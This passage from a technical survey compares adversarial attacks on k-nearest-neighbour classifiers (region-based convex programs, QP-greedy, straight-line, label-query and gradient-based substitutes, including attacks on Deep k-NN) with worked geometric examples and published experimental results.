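For k = 3, the closest other-class point is at 10, and it lies in the cell where the three nearest neighbours are the points at 10, 11 and 12. The input must change by 6 to enter that cell, because it must be at least as close to 12 as to 0. The attack misses the cell of the points at 0, 10 and 11, where the other class wins by two votes to one. This cell runs from 5 to 6 and contains no training point.

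| k | ε* | Approximate region-based attack | Nearer adversarial cells missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The training points of the other class lie well inside the area where all k neighbours belong to that class. The shortest attack needs only a bare majority of those neighbours, so it ends in a cell where the vote is divided. An attack that heads for the training points has to get close to more points than a majority requires, and this excess grows with k.

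The error also depends on the gap between the classes. If the gap is g instead of 10, and g is larger than k − 1, the attack's change is longer than the minimum by a fraction (k − 1)/g. The error is therefore small for two tight groups of points that are far apart, but a gap only slightly larger than k − 1 can nearly double the length of the change.

Yang and colleagues suggest also searching the regions next to those that contain training points, but leave this as an open question. This wider search would solve the one-dimensional example for k = 3, because the missed cell borders the one the attack finds. For k = 9, the best cell is four steps away, and searching the neighbouring cell would only reduce the change from 9 to 8. GeoAdEx also searches outward through neighbouring cells, but it starts at the input and so reaches the divided cells first.

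### Training points outvoted by their neighbours

Yang and colleagues state that the approximate attack always produces a valid adversarial example. They argue that the classifier gives each selected training point a label other than f(z), and that the label is constant throughout a region, so the label of the whole region containing that point also differs from f(z).

The argument holds if the attacker selects points by their predicted labels, as in the steps above, but it can fail if the attacker selects them by their training labels. With one neighbour, the two rules are the same, apart from duplicate points, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. With several neighbours, a training point's neighbours can outvote it, and its region then has the label of the surrounding class. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the heuristic as a search of cells that contain a training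 point from a wrong class, which, taken literally, means selecting by training label.

In the worked example with k = 3, the input is z = (0, 0), the same-class points are a₁ = (−1, 0), a₂ = (2, 1) and a₃ = (2, −2), and the other-class points are b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (5, 0). Suppose we add a third other-class point, b₃ = (−3.5, 0). It is the closest other-class point to z, but its two nearest neighbours are a₁ and a₂, so the classifier gives its position the original label.

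The region of b₃, a₁ and a₂ is only 0.36 from z. An attacker who selected b₃ by its training label would solve the program for this region and get a change of length 0.36, which does not alter the predicted label. The shortest change that does has length 2.36. If the attacker kept the shortest solution without checking it, they would greatly underestimate the classifier's robustness, whereas most weak attacks overestimate it.

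The remedy takes little extra computation. The attacker already has to find the k nearest neighbours of each selected training point to set up that point's program, and can count their votes at the same time. If the original label wins, the attacker discards the region.

Selecting by predicted label also includes any same-class point surrounded by other-class points, because the classifier gives its position a different label. This can add useful regions that selection by training label would miss, since the vote is divided there.

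### QP-greedy

Wang and colleagues choose the points that should win the vote, without requiring any training point to lie in the region. For k = 3, their fuller search takes the other-class point closest to z and pairs it with others of its class, in order of distance from it. For each pair, the attacker solves a program and then tries ignoring different points from z's class.

A faster version, QP-greedy, does this for one group of points:

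1. Choose a cluster of (k + 1)/2 other-class points that all have the same label.
2. Find the shortest change that brings every point in the cluster at least as close as every same-class point. If no such change exists, choose another cluster.
3. Choose (k − 1)/2 same-class points that have nonzero multipliers in this solution.
4. Remove the constraints for those points and solve the program again.

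The multipliers show which same-class points are worth excusing. Each of these points has one constraint for each member of the cluster, and excusing the point removes all of them. If the multipliers on those constraints are all zero, the solution stays the same, because the other multipliers still prove that no shorter change satisfies the remaining constraints. If any of them is nonzero, excusing the point may allow a shorter change.

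In the one-dimensional example with k = 3, the natural cluster is 10 and 11. The first program moves the input to 5.5, halfway between 0 and 11. Only the same-class point at 0 has a nonzero multiplier, and dropping its constraints moves the solution to 5, the true minimum.

For k = 3, trying every same-class point with a nonzero multiplier finds the best one to excuse for a given cluster. This is not enough for larger k. With k = 5 and a cluster at 10, 11 and 12, the first program moves the input to 6, and again only the point at 0 has a nonzero multiplier. The attacker may excuse two points, but the point at −1 affects the solution only after the point at 0 is excused. Solving again with the point at 0 excused gives a change of 5.5, and then excusing the point at −1 as well gives the minimum of 5. QP-greedy selects all the excused points at once, so it can't use the information from the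 intermediate program.

In high dimensions, programs usually have plenty of nonzero multipliers, and the difficulty is choosing among them. The one-neighbour programs on MNIST had about 50 each. If 50 same-class points had nonzero multipliers, there would be 50 possible choices for k = 3, 1,225 for k = 5 and 230,300 for k = 9. QP-greedy tries only one, and the published pseudocode gives no rule for choosing it.

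With two classes, both programs give valid attacks, up to ties. With more classes, the first program still does, but the second can fail if the constraints compare the cluster only with same-class points. Suppose k = 5 and the attacker excuses two same-class points. The altered input's neighbours could be those two points, one point from the cluster, and one point from each of two further classes. The original label would then win with two votes. The attacker can prevent this by also requiring the cluster to be at least as close as every point from the further classes. The attacker can also check the label after solving the second program and return to the first program's solution if the attack fails.

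### The two selection rules on one example

In the original worked example, without b₃, both b₁ and b₂ have a₂ as their third neighbour. The approximate region-based attack therefore searches only one of the three adversarial cells. That cell happens to contain the closest adversarial point, so the attack finds the minimum of 2.36.

QP-greedy has only one possible cluster, b₁ and b₂. Its first program gives the change (3.17, −0.5), of length 3.21, with nonzero multipliers of 0.87 for a₂ and 0.19 for a₃. Dropping a₂ from the constraints gives the minimum, while dropping a₃ gives a change of length 3.16. Choosing the point with the largest multiplier would work here, but this rule can fail because a multiplier measures only the effect of relaxing a constraint slightly, not of removing it.

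One more same-class point, a₄, is enough to separate the two methods:

| Position of a₄ | ε* | Approximate region-based attack | QP-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No a₄ | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 or 3.16 |
| (6, 0) | 2.36 | 3.78 | 2.36 or 3.16 |
| (4.5, 0) | 3.21 | 3.21 | no usable cluster |

At (6, 0), a₄ is on the far side of b₁ and b₂ and does not affect the best attack. But it replaces a₂ as their third neighbour, so the approximate attack now searches only the cell of b₁, b₂ and a₄. To enter this cell, the input must move closer to a₄ than to a₁, a₂ and a₃, even though a₄ votes for the original label. The resulting change is 60 per cent longer than the minimum. QP-greedy is unaffected because it never requires the input to be close to a same-class point.

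At (4.5, 0), a₄ lies between b₁ and b₂. No input is at least as close to both b₁ and b₂ as it is to a₄, so the first program of QP-greedy has no solution, and there is no other cluster to try. A successful attack exists because the attacker can excuse a₄, but QP-greedy excuses points only after solving the first program. The approximate region-based attack succeeds because b₁, b₂ and a₄ are the three nearest neighbours of b₁.

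The first program also has no solution whenever a same-class point is a weighted average of the points in the cluster. For any input, the weighted average of the squared distances to the cluster's points is larger than the squared distance to that same-class point, so at least one point in the cluster is farther from the input than the same-class point is. This is mainly a problem in low dimensions. When there are enough dimensions for every ranking of the training points by distance to occur, the first program is solvable for every cluster.

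QP-greedy also has smaller programs than the region-based attack, because it leaves out comparisons that do not affect the vote.

The cluster approach can also benefit more from extra computing time. With two classes, an attacker who tried every cluster and every set of excused points would solve the complete list of programs and find ε*. Sitawarin and colleagues could keep increasing both the number of trials and the number of neighbours considered in the released version of this attack. The list is far too long to finish for most data sets, but no fixed limit prevents the attack from reaching the best region.

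Stopping either search early gives no lower bound on ε*, because neither method orders the regions so that the unsearched ones must be farther away than those already searched.

Both methods also need the neighbour ranking to give linear constraints on the input. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that it does not when a classifier applies k-NN to the internal features of a neural network. The cells are still polyhedra in feature space, but because the network is nonlinear, the corresponding sets of inputs are not generally polyhedra, so the attacker can no longer find the nearest input in a cell with a single convex program.

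## Heuristics that avoid the regions: straight lines, label queries and gradient descent

An attacker can also find successful changes without using the regions. The simplest methods move the input in a straight line towards training points of another class until the predicted label changes. Others improve the direction step by step, using either the predicted labels alone or the gradient of a smooth function that replaces the vote. These methods are fast, but they give only upper bounds on ε*.

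### Moving in a straight line

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) moves the input a fixed distance r towards the nearest training point with a different label and measures how accuracy falls as r grows. The printed formula subtracts the two points in the wrong order, so as written it would move the input away from the training point.

When the classifier uses several neighbours, attackers usually move the input towards an average of training points. One of the attacks Yang and colleagues compare moves it towards the centre of the k nearest other-class points. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) tried two other targets. One is the mean of all training points in a class, using the class whose mean is closest to the input. The other is the centre of a small cluster, which the attacker builds by starting with the nearest other-class point and repeatedly adding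 the point with the same label closest to the cluster's centre, until there are enough points for a majority.

The classifier may not give the centre of a cluster the same label as the cluster's members. Suppose the same-class points are at −1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, the other-class points are at 2, 10 and 11, and the input is at 0. With k = 3, the cluster consists of 2 and 10, and its centre is 6. The three training points closest to 6 are 5, 4 and 3, so the attack fails. The class-mean attack succeeds because the mean is 7.67 and the label changes at 7.5. Sitawarin and Wagner also found that the cluster attack failed far more often than the class-mean attack on MNIST.

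The straight-line attacks use binary search to find where the label changes, which can miss the first crossing. In this example, with k = 1, the label changes at a distance of 1.5 from the input, changes back at 2.5, and changes again at 7.5. A binary search between the input and the class mean first tests 3.83, finds the original label there, and ends at 7.5, five times the distance to the first crossing.

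Even the shortest label-changing move along a line can be considerably longer than the minimum. The worked example has same-class points a₁ = (−1, 0), a₂ = (2, 1) and a₃ = (2, −2), other-class points b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (5, 0), and the input z = (0, 0). With k = 3, the shortest change that alters the label is (2, 1.25), of length 2.36. The cluster centre and the class mean are both at (4.5, 0), and moving straight towards them changes the label only after a distance of 2.83, which is 20 per cent longer than the minimum.

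### Choosing the direction by label queries

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, search for the best direction instead of fixing it in advance. For a direction θ, they define g(θ) as the smallest λ > 0 for which

f(z + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(z).

The function g gives the distance to the first label change in a given direction, so its smallest value over all directions is exactly ε*. The attacker can compute g from labels alone, so the method can be used on any classifier, including one without a gradient.

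The attack starts in the direction of an example from another class. It tests points at regular intervals until the label changes, then finds the crossing by binary search. To improve the direction, it adds a small random vector βu to θ and computes

((g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β) · u.

This vector points along u if the new direction is worse and along −u if the new direction is better. The attacker averages 20 such estimates and moves θ in the direction opposite to the average. Each new value of g is close to the last one, so the attacker can start searching there and widen the search range by 1 per cent at a time until it contains the crossing.

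In tests on a neural network for MNIST, the mean ℓ2 change was 1.19 after about 23,000 queries per image and 1.01 after about 126,000, compared with 0.99 for a standard white-box attack. Cheng and colleagues also attacked boosted decision trees, which have no gradient, and Yang and colleagues later used the method on k-NN.

A search that starts in a bad direction can still miss the true minimum. In the worked example with k = 3, g has two local minima: the true minimum of 2.36, in the direction of (2, 1.25), and another of 3.16, in the direction of (3, −1). A search that starts towards b₁ has g = 2.83, and small steps turn its direction upwards to the true minimum. One that starts more than about 9 degrees below the horizontal ends at the other minimum, unless a random step carries it over the ridge between them.

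Cheng and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where the gradient of g is small, and bound the number of steps this takes. Their main theorem assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but the boundary of a k-NN classifier consists of flat pieces, and g has kinks where these pieces meet. The best direction is often at a kink, as it is here. Cheng and colleagues mention a weaker bound for functions with kinks, but neither bound guarantees that the method finds the global minimum.

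Most of the queries go into the binary searches. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs fewer queries because it uses only the sign of each difference, which shows whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the new direction. One query at the old distance determines that sign. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still traces one of the two main lines of label-only attack to these methods. The other line estimates which way the boundary faces at the current point.

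A white-box attacker can compute g for k-NN without queries. Along a straight line, the difference between the squared distances to any two training points changes at a constant rate, so the attacker can use a formula to find where the line crosses each bisector.

### The soft nearest neighbour

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied whether adversarial examples made for one kind of classifier also fool others. They needed a gradient for the 1-NN classifier, so they replaced the nearest training point with a weighted average over all of them. The share of a class c at an input x is

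s_c(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/t) / Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/t),

where the upper sum covers the training points of class c and the lower sum covers all the training points. The bandwidth t controls how quickly a point's weight falls with distance. Papernot and colleagues use t = 1, while *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* tunes it to make the attack as strong as possible, and settles on 0.1 for MNIST. As t approaches zero, the nearest point takes all the weight and the substitute becomes the 1-NN rule.

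The gradient has a simple geometric meaning. Let m_same be the average of the same-class points, weighted as in the formula, and m_other the weighted average of the rest. The share of the original class falls fastest in the direction

m_other − m_same.

For very small t, this is the direction from the nearest same-class point to the nearest other-class point, which is perpendicular to their bisector.

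In the worked example with k = 1, an attacker who uses a very small t and tiny steps first moves the input right, because the nearest points of each class are a₁ and b₁. Once a₂ is closer than a₁, the direction becomes b₁ − a₂ = (2, −1), and the input moves down as well. At a height of −0.5, a₃ is as close as a₂, and its upward push balances the downward push from a₂, so the input moves right to the corner at (2.5, −0.5). This corner is the exact minimum, and the straight line misses it. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum in general.

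Papernot and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method rather than tiny steps. It changes every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With t = 1, the direction at z is about (4.94, −0.02), so almost all of the benefit comes from moving right, but the sign method moves along (1, −1). It must change each coordinate by 8.5 to change the label, although the minimum ℓ∞ change is 2.5. Yang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the input back into the allowed range whenever it leaves.

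A small t can also make the gradient vanish numerically. Attackers usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of s_c for the original class. This gradient equals the direction above multiplied by 2/t and by the other classes' share. At z with t = 0.1, that share is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the input does not move. Computing the difference between the logarithms of the two classes' total weights avoids the problem.

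For k > 1, this substitute approximates the wrong rule. At (2.5, −0.5), the three nearest neighbours are b₁, a₂ and a₃, so a 3-NN classifier still gives the original label. A larger t lets more points affect the result, but the substitute still has no cut-off at the k-th neighbour.

### Counting votes with a soft threshold

A training point has a vote only if it is no farther away than the k-th nearest neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack approximates this cut-off with a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4u)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around u = 0. The attacker chooses m training points as guide samples and minimises

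Σ wᵢ σ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖ − η),

where η is the threshold distance. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a guide with the new label and −1 for one with the original label. The sum therefore falls when other-class guides come inside the threshold and when same-class guides leave it.

Finding the k nearest neighbours again at every step would be slow, so Sitawarin and Wagner fix η in advance at the average distance from a training point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. They choose the guides once, taking the m points closest to z from the class whose mean is closest. To keep the ℓ2 change small, they add a penalty on ‖δ‖² and find its weight by binary search, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure.

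The sigmoid is nearly flat far from the threshold, so a guide 3 units outside it has about 1/40,000 of the pull of one at the threshold. When two guides are both far outside and one is a unit farther than the other, the nearer has about 55 times the pull. With k = 3, however, the attacker needs two votes, and the farther of the two guides usually determines how far the input must move.

In the worked example, the only possible guides, b₁ and b₂, are both on the horizontal axis. The attack therefore moves along that axis, and its change of 2.83 is no smaller than the straight line's.

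In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner dropped the sigmoid because it made no noticeable difference to their results on neural-network features. On unprocessed inputs, this would take the attack back to a straight line. If all the guides have the new label, minimising Σ‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖² + c‖δ‖² gives

δ = (m/(m + c)) · (x̄ − z),

where x̄ is the mean of the guides. Changing c only moves the input along the line to their centre.

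### The hinge loss of 2020

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sigmoid with a hinge, a function that is zero once a condition holds and grows with the size of any violation. The attack minimises

Σ max{wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²,

where Δ is the small margin that prevents ties. An other-class guide pulls on the input until it is inside the threshold, and a same-class guide pushes until it is outside. The pull of an other-class guide is proportional to its distance, so the farther guides now matter more. The hinge also avoids the numerical overflow and underflow that the exponential in the sigmoid can cause.

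Half of the guides are other-class points with the same label, and the other half are the nearest same-class points. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend k + 1 guides when k is odd. If all (k + 1)/2 other-class guides are inside an up-to-date threshold, they are among the k nearest neighbours and win the vote. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at z, with a little random noise.
2. Take gradient steps on the loss. Every p steps, set η to the current distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and choose the guides again.
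3. Check the label regularly, and save the altered input if it has a new label and the change is the shortest so far.
4. Repeat with other values of c, chosen by binary search.
5. Repeat the whole process from each of the q nearest training points that the classifier gives another label.

In the experiments on ordinary k-NN, p was 20 and q was 3. The extra starting points ensure that some runs begin with a successful change, which matters most when the gradient attack gets stuck. An attacker can strengthen the method by running it once for each possible new label, which takes correspondingly more computation.

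The worked example with k = 3 shows what the loss gets wrong. The four guides are b₁, b₂, a₁ and a₂, and the third nearest neighbour of z is a₃, so η² = 8. The two other-class guides are outside the threshold and the two same-class guides are inside it, so all four terms are active. Their gradients at δ = 0 are:

| Guide | Squared distance from z | Contribution to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 16 | (8, 0) |
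| b₂ | 25 | (10, 0) |
| a₁ | 1 | (2, 0) |
| a₂ | 5 | (−4, −2) |

The norm penalty has no gradient at δ = 0, so the first step is along (16, −2), to the right and slightly down. The shortest change goes up and to the right, ending at (2, 1.25), which is 0.25 from a₂. Under the 3-NN rule, one same-class point can remain among the neighbours, and a₂ is the best one to leave. The loss doesn't account for this, so minimising it moves the input away from a₂. Continuing in this first direction would require a change of 3.11.

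Choosing the guides again can partly correct the path. At (2, −0.25), on the same line, the two nearest same-class points are a₂ and a₃. Before the norm penalty is applied, the step is along (10, 2), slightly upwards. But the loss now pushes the input away from both a₂ and a₃.

This problem gets worse as k increases. For the loss to be close to zero with up-to-date guides, no same-class point can be strictly inside the threshold, so at least the k − 1 nearest neighbours must come from other classes, although a majority requires only (k + 1)/2. The attack can still find smaller changes because it saves any successful input it reaches, even if the loss is well above zero.

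### Learning the vote, and averaging distances

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, train a small neural network to predict how the k neighbours vote, and then attack that network. If p_c(x) is the true share of votes for class c and q_c(x) is the network's prediction, the training loss for an input is

Σ p_c(x) log(p_c(x)/q_c(x)) − 0.3 log q_y(x),

where the sum covers all the classes and y is the label that wins the vote. The first part measures how far the predicted shares are from the true ones, and the second rewards predicting the winner. If 40 of 75 neighbours vote for one class and 35 for another, the winning label alone does not reveal how close the vote is. The shares do, which helps the attacker find inputs near the boundary.

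The attacker no longer has to find neighbours at every step, but the imitation may be poor near the k-NN boundary. The network is a single fully connected layer on top of features from a larger network, so it can separate two classes only with one flat boundary in feature space, while the boundary of k-NN can have many pieces. Li and colleagues report that the imitation is 98.75 per cent accurate on clean MNIST digits, against 98.98 for k-NN, but two classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary images can still have boundaries in different places.

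Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, use a substitute that needs no training. For each class, they find the K members closest to the original input and compute their average distance, D_c, from the altered input. In the version based on Euclidean distance, the attacker maximises

−log(exp(−D_y/τ) / Σ exp(−D_c/τ)),

where y is the original class, the sum covers all the classes, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in distance. A second version uses the angle between feature vectors instead of distance. The attack keeps every pixel within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of its original value, so it tests whether a change of that size succeeds and does not look for the smallest one.

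This loss compares average distances instead of counting votes, so one very close same-class point can outweigh several other-class points that would win a majority. In the worked example, with K = 2, the first gradient is along (1.05, −0.22), which points away from a₂, as with the hinge loss.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the mutual information between the altered input and nearby same-class points, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The bound is log(C − 1) minus the expected loss, where C is the number of classes. They give this as a reason the attack should work even when the attacker doesn't know the exact layers or k. However, raising the loss only lowers the bound, and the mutual information itself could stay high, so their experiments are better evidence for the attack.

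### Errors of the substitute and errors of the optimiser

A gradient attack can fail to reach ε* because of an error in the substitute or in the optimiser. If the substitute's loss is lowest at the wrong input, even a perfect search would return a change that is too long. The error is in the optimiser when the loss is lowest at a good input but gradient descent does not find it.

At (2, 1.25), the best attack in the worked example with k = 3, all the substitutes that use same-class points still favour the original class. The soft nearest neighbour with t = 1 gives that class a share of 99.6 per cent, and the ASK loss with K = 2 and τ = 1 gives it 74 per cent. The first part of the hinge loss is 10.5, almost all of it from a₂. With the hinge loss's original four guides, this part is almost zero at (3, −1), but reaching that point requires a change 34 per cent longer than the minimum. Taking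 more or smaller steps would not change these values.

By contrast, the label-query attack has no substitute error, because the minimum of g is ε*. If it returns the direction of (3, −1), the search has stopped at the wrong local minimum. The sign method's diagonal move with k = 1 is also mainly an optimisation error, since small steps on a soft nearest-neighbour loss can reach the exact answer in the same example.

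The two kinds of error need different remedies. More starting points and more steps improve the optimisation, while more up-to-date guides and thresholds make the hinge loss a better substitute. Sitawarin and Wagner made both kinds of improvement in 2020 but reported their combined effect, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

An attacker can also correct a poor substitute by finishing with a search that uses the true labels. The hinge loss's first direction, (16, −2), is about 7 degrees below the horizontal, and the ridge of g is at about 9 degrees. A label-query search starting from this direction with small steps would therefore turn upwards and reach the minimum of 2.36.

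### When a neural network computes the features

k-NN is inaccurate on many image data sets when it compares pixels directly, so several defences apply it to features that a neural network computes. The convex programs then no longer find the shortest change to the input, because their constraints are linear in the features but not in δ. Solving them in feature space would give the attacker a list of features that might not belong to any valid image.

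A gradient attack needs only a loss with a useful gradient, so it still works when the classifier compares features computed by a network. The attacker replaces each distance between inputs with the distance between their features, and computes the gradient back through the network to the pixels. Straight-line moves and label queries still work too, because they use only the classifier's predicted label. Of the methods that use the training points to improve the direction, only gradient attacks work on such a classifier.

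The best-known target is Deep k-NN, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* to make neural networks more robust and easier to interpret. It searches for neighbours in several layers of a network and adds up their votes. Papernot and McDaniel tested it with an attack that makes the first-layer features of the input resemble those of one image from another class. When Sitawarin and Wagner repeated this attack on MNIST in 2019, with a limit of 0.2 on the change to each pixel, the classifier was still 88.9 per cent accurate. Their own attack, which sums the sigmoid loss over all the layers, reduced accuracy to 17.4 per cent.

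*AdvKNN* reports reducing accuracy to 5.71 per cent (5.97 per cent in its results table) in a similar test, with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.49 instead of 3.48. The imitation network did not always help. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, an iterative attack reduced the accuracy of a k-NN classifier that used the original neural network's features to 5.8 per cent when it targeted that network, but only to 7.5 per cent when it targeted the imitation.

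The hinge attack of 2020 looks for the smallest change instead. Sitawarin and Wagner tested it on 100 MNIST digits per classifier, using features from normally trained and adversarially trained networks. The mean ℓ2 changes were:

| Classifier | Network training | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | normal | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep k-NN | adversarial | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on one layer | normal | 2.10 | 1.52 |
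| k-NN on one layer | adversarial | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' defence | normal | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues' defence | adversarial | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The 2019 attack failed on a few digits for the one-layer classifiers, while the 2020 attack always succeeded. Dubey and colleagues' defence combines features from several layers and averages the network's outputs for the neighbours. When the networks were used without k-NN, a standard attack needed a mean change of 1.40 for the normal network and 2.83 for the adversarially trained one.

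These results reversed an earlier conclusion. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* reported that replacing the last layer of an adversarially trained network with k-NN raised the mean change needed for evasion from 2.91 to 3.04. With the better attack, the mean change for k-NN on one layer of such a network was only 2.30, less than for the network alone. The two experiments used different values of k, but the old attack gave 2.93 in the second experiment, so the stronger attack accounts for most of the drop.

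Deep k-NN also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low when too many neighbours have a different label. An attacker who wants to escape detection therefore needs more than a majority of neighbours with the new label. When Sitawarin and Wagner required about 98 per cent of the neighbours to have it, the mean change nearly doubled, from 1.75 to 3.39. Requiring all of them raised it to 4.03, a change that people can easily see. In the 2019 tests, rejecting inputs that scored below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.8 to 91.2 per cent, and 28 per cent of the adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.2 still passed.

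Wang, Chen and colleagues moved to harder images. They attacked Deep k-NN with five neighbours on an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The remaining accuracy was:

| Layers used for k-NN | ASK | AdvKNN | 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Fourth block | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
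| Both blocks | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |

ASK was also the strongest of the three on Imagenette, a set of ten classes of larger photographs. The comparison leaves out the 2020 hinge attack, so it does not show whether that attack or ASK is better. An attacker using ASK does not need to know exactly where the classifier searches for neighbours. When the classifier used only the fourth block, attacking the third and fourth blocks together left 37.1 per cent accuracy, almost the same as attacking the fourth alone, while attacking only the third left 55.2 per cent.

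The network that computes the features can also make the optimiser fail. In one of Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 experiments, a k-NN classifier on features from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed very robust to their gradient attack. On the first hundred test digits, however, the boundary attack, a label-only random walk along the decision boundary, found much smaller changes, with a mean size of about 2.0. They suspect that the network's gradients were misleading. On two other networks, the gradient attack did as well as the boundary attack or better, so the loss was probably not the main problem.

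One can still prove a lower bound if the network never increases distances. Let F(x) be the features of an input x, and suppose that F is 1-Lipschitz, meaning ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs. A change of length r to the input then moves its features by at most r, so any lower bound on the distance to an adversarial cell in feature space is also a lower bound on ε*. Sitawarin and Wagner trained such a network for MNIST, applied 1-NN to its first layer, and used the triangle-inequality bound. The mean lower bound was 0.86, while their gradient attack needed a mean change of 1.82.

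The true mean is therefore between these two numbers. The exact convex programs could raise the lower bound, even though they can no longer produce the attack. Solving them in feature space would give the exact distance from F(z) to the nearest adversarial cell, which is at least as large as the triangle-inequality bound. The new bound could still be well below ε*, because the network may shrink some distances greatly.

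## Experiments with one neighbour, where the exact answer is known

With one neighbour, researchers can compute ε* for every test input and measure how much larger each attack's perturbation is. Three groups have published such comparisons, and their results differ widely. The soft nearest-neighbour attack found perturbations within about 10 per cent of the minimum in one study, but up to six times the minimum in another.

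### Full-size images and Euclidean changes

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, using all 784 pixels. They attacked 100 correctly classified inputs from each data set, measured the size of the changes in the ℓ2 norm, and tuned every attack to succeed on all the inputs. Their server had one Intel E5-2650V4 processor and one NVIDIA V100 graphics card. The times below are totals for 100 inputs, averaged over five runs.

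| Method | MNIST: mean size | Ratio to ε* | Seconds | Fashion-MNIST: mean size | Ratio to ε* | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.491 | 1.00 | 178 | 1.128 | 1.00 | 131 |
| Certified lower bound | 1.370 | 0.92 | 102 | 1.073 | 0.95 | 101 |
| One convex program | 1.530 | 1.03 | 44 | 1.142 | 1.01 | 38 |
| Ten convex programs | 1.491 | 1.00 | 108 | 1.128 | 1.00 | 66 |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 1.616 | 1.08 | 164 | 1.264 | 1.12 | 146 |
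| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.18 | 512 | 1.413 | 1.25 | 504 |
| Straight line, one target | 1.851 | 1.24 | 145 | 1.446 | 1.28 | 116 |
| Straight line to class mean | 4.561 | 3.06 | 41 | 4.179 | 3.70 | 39 |

On MNIST, solving the program for only the nearest other-class point gives a change 3 per cent longer than the minimum, in about a quarter of the time of the soft nearest-neighbour attack. Solving ten programs matches the exact mean to three decimals. The exact method takes another 69 seconds, mostly to prove that no other candidate is better.

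The straight-line attack also moves the input toward nearby points of another class, so most of its excess over the minimum norm comes from the direction of the move. Trying ten targets instead of one reduces this excess only a little and, in this implementation, takes almost three times as long as the exact computation.

The lower bound alone shows that the ten-program attack is at most 9 per cent above the minimum on average for MNIST. Wang and colleagues report only bounds for a second test, in which the classifier had to tell the digit 0 from 8. The mean minimum change lies between the lower bound of 2.268 and the 2.494 needed by an attack that solves one program. The straight-line attack needed 2.894, which is between 16 and 28 per cent above the minimum, and moving towards the class mean needed 5.282.

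Simpler lower bounds can be much looser. For one nearest-prototype classifier on MNIST, the triangle-inequality bound certified 34.4 per cent of the test digits against changes of up to 1.58, while Voráček and Hein's exact computation certified 67.1 per cent. For a classifier they trained, the one-constraint bound certified 67 per cent in under two seconds, and the exact figure was 73 per cent.

### Smaller data sets and ℓ∞ changes

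Yang and colleagues compared attacks on nine two-class data sets, using 100 correctly classified inputs from each. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and used the ℓ∞ norm to measure how much an attack changed an input. For the image data, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the 784 pixels with 25 weighted combinations of them that capture most of the variation. They ran the attacks on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 32 GB of memory, and solved the convex programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

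The table gives the exact mean of ε* and the ratio of each attack's mean change to it:

| Data set | Training points | Features | ε* | Straight line | Label queries | Soft nearest neighbour | Approximate region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 0.151 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 483 | 10 | 0.137 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 0.066 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.02 |
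| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 0.035 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 12,000 | 25 | 0.029 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.03 |
| Dress or sandal | 12,000 | 25 | 0.075 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.03 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 0.090 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Halfmoon | 2,000 | 2 | 0.058 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Digit 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 25 | 0.070 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.04 |

The three attacks that do not solve convex programs usually need perturbations with two to four times the minimum norm. They do worst at distinguishing T-shirts from shirts in Fashion-MNIST, where ε* averages 0.029 but these attacks need 0.080, 0.140 and 0.187. Surprisingly, the straight-line attack is the best of the three on every data set except Australian, even though the other two can adjust their direction as they go.

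The approximate region-based attack comes within about 4 per cent of the minimum norm in every experiment. It can miss the best region only when that region's training point is not among the nearest ones it considers.

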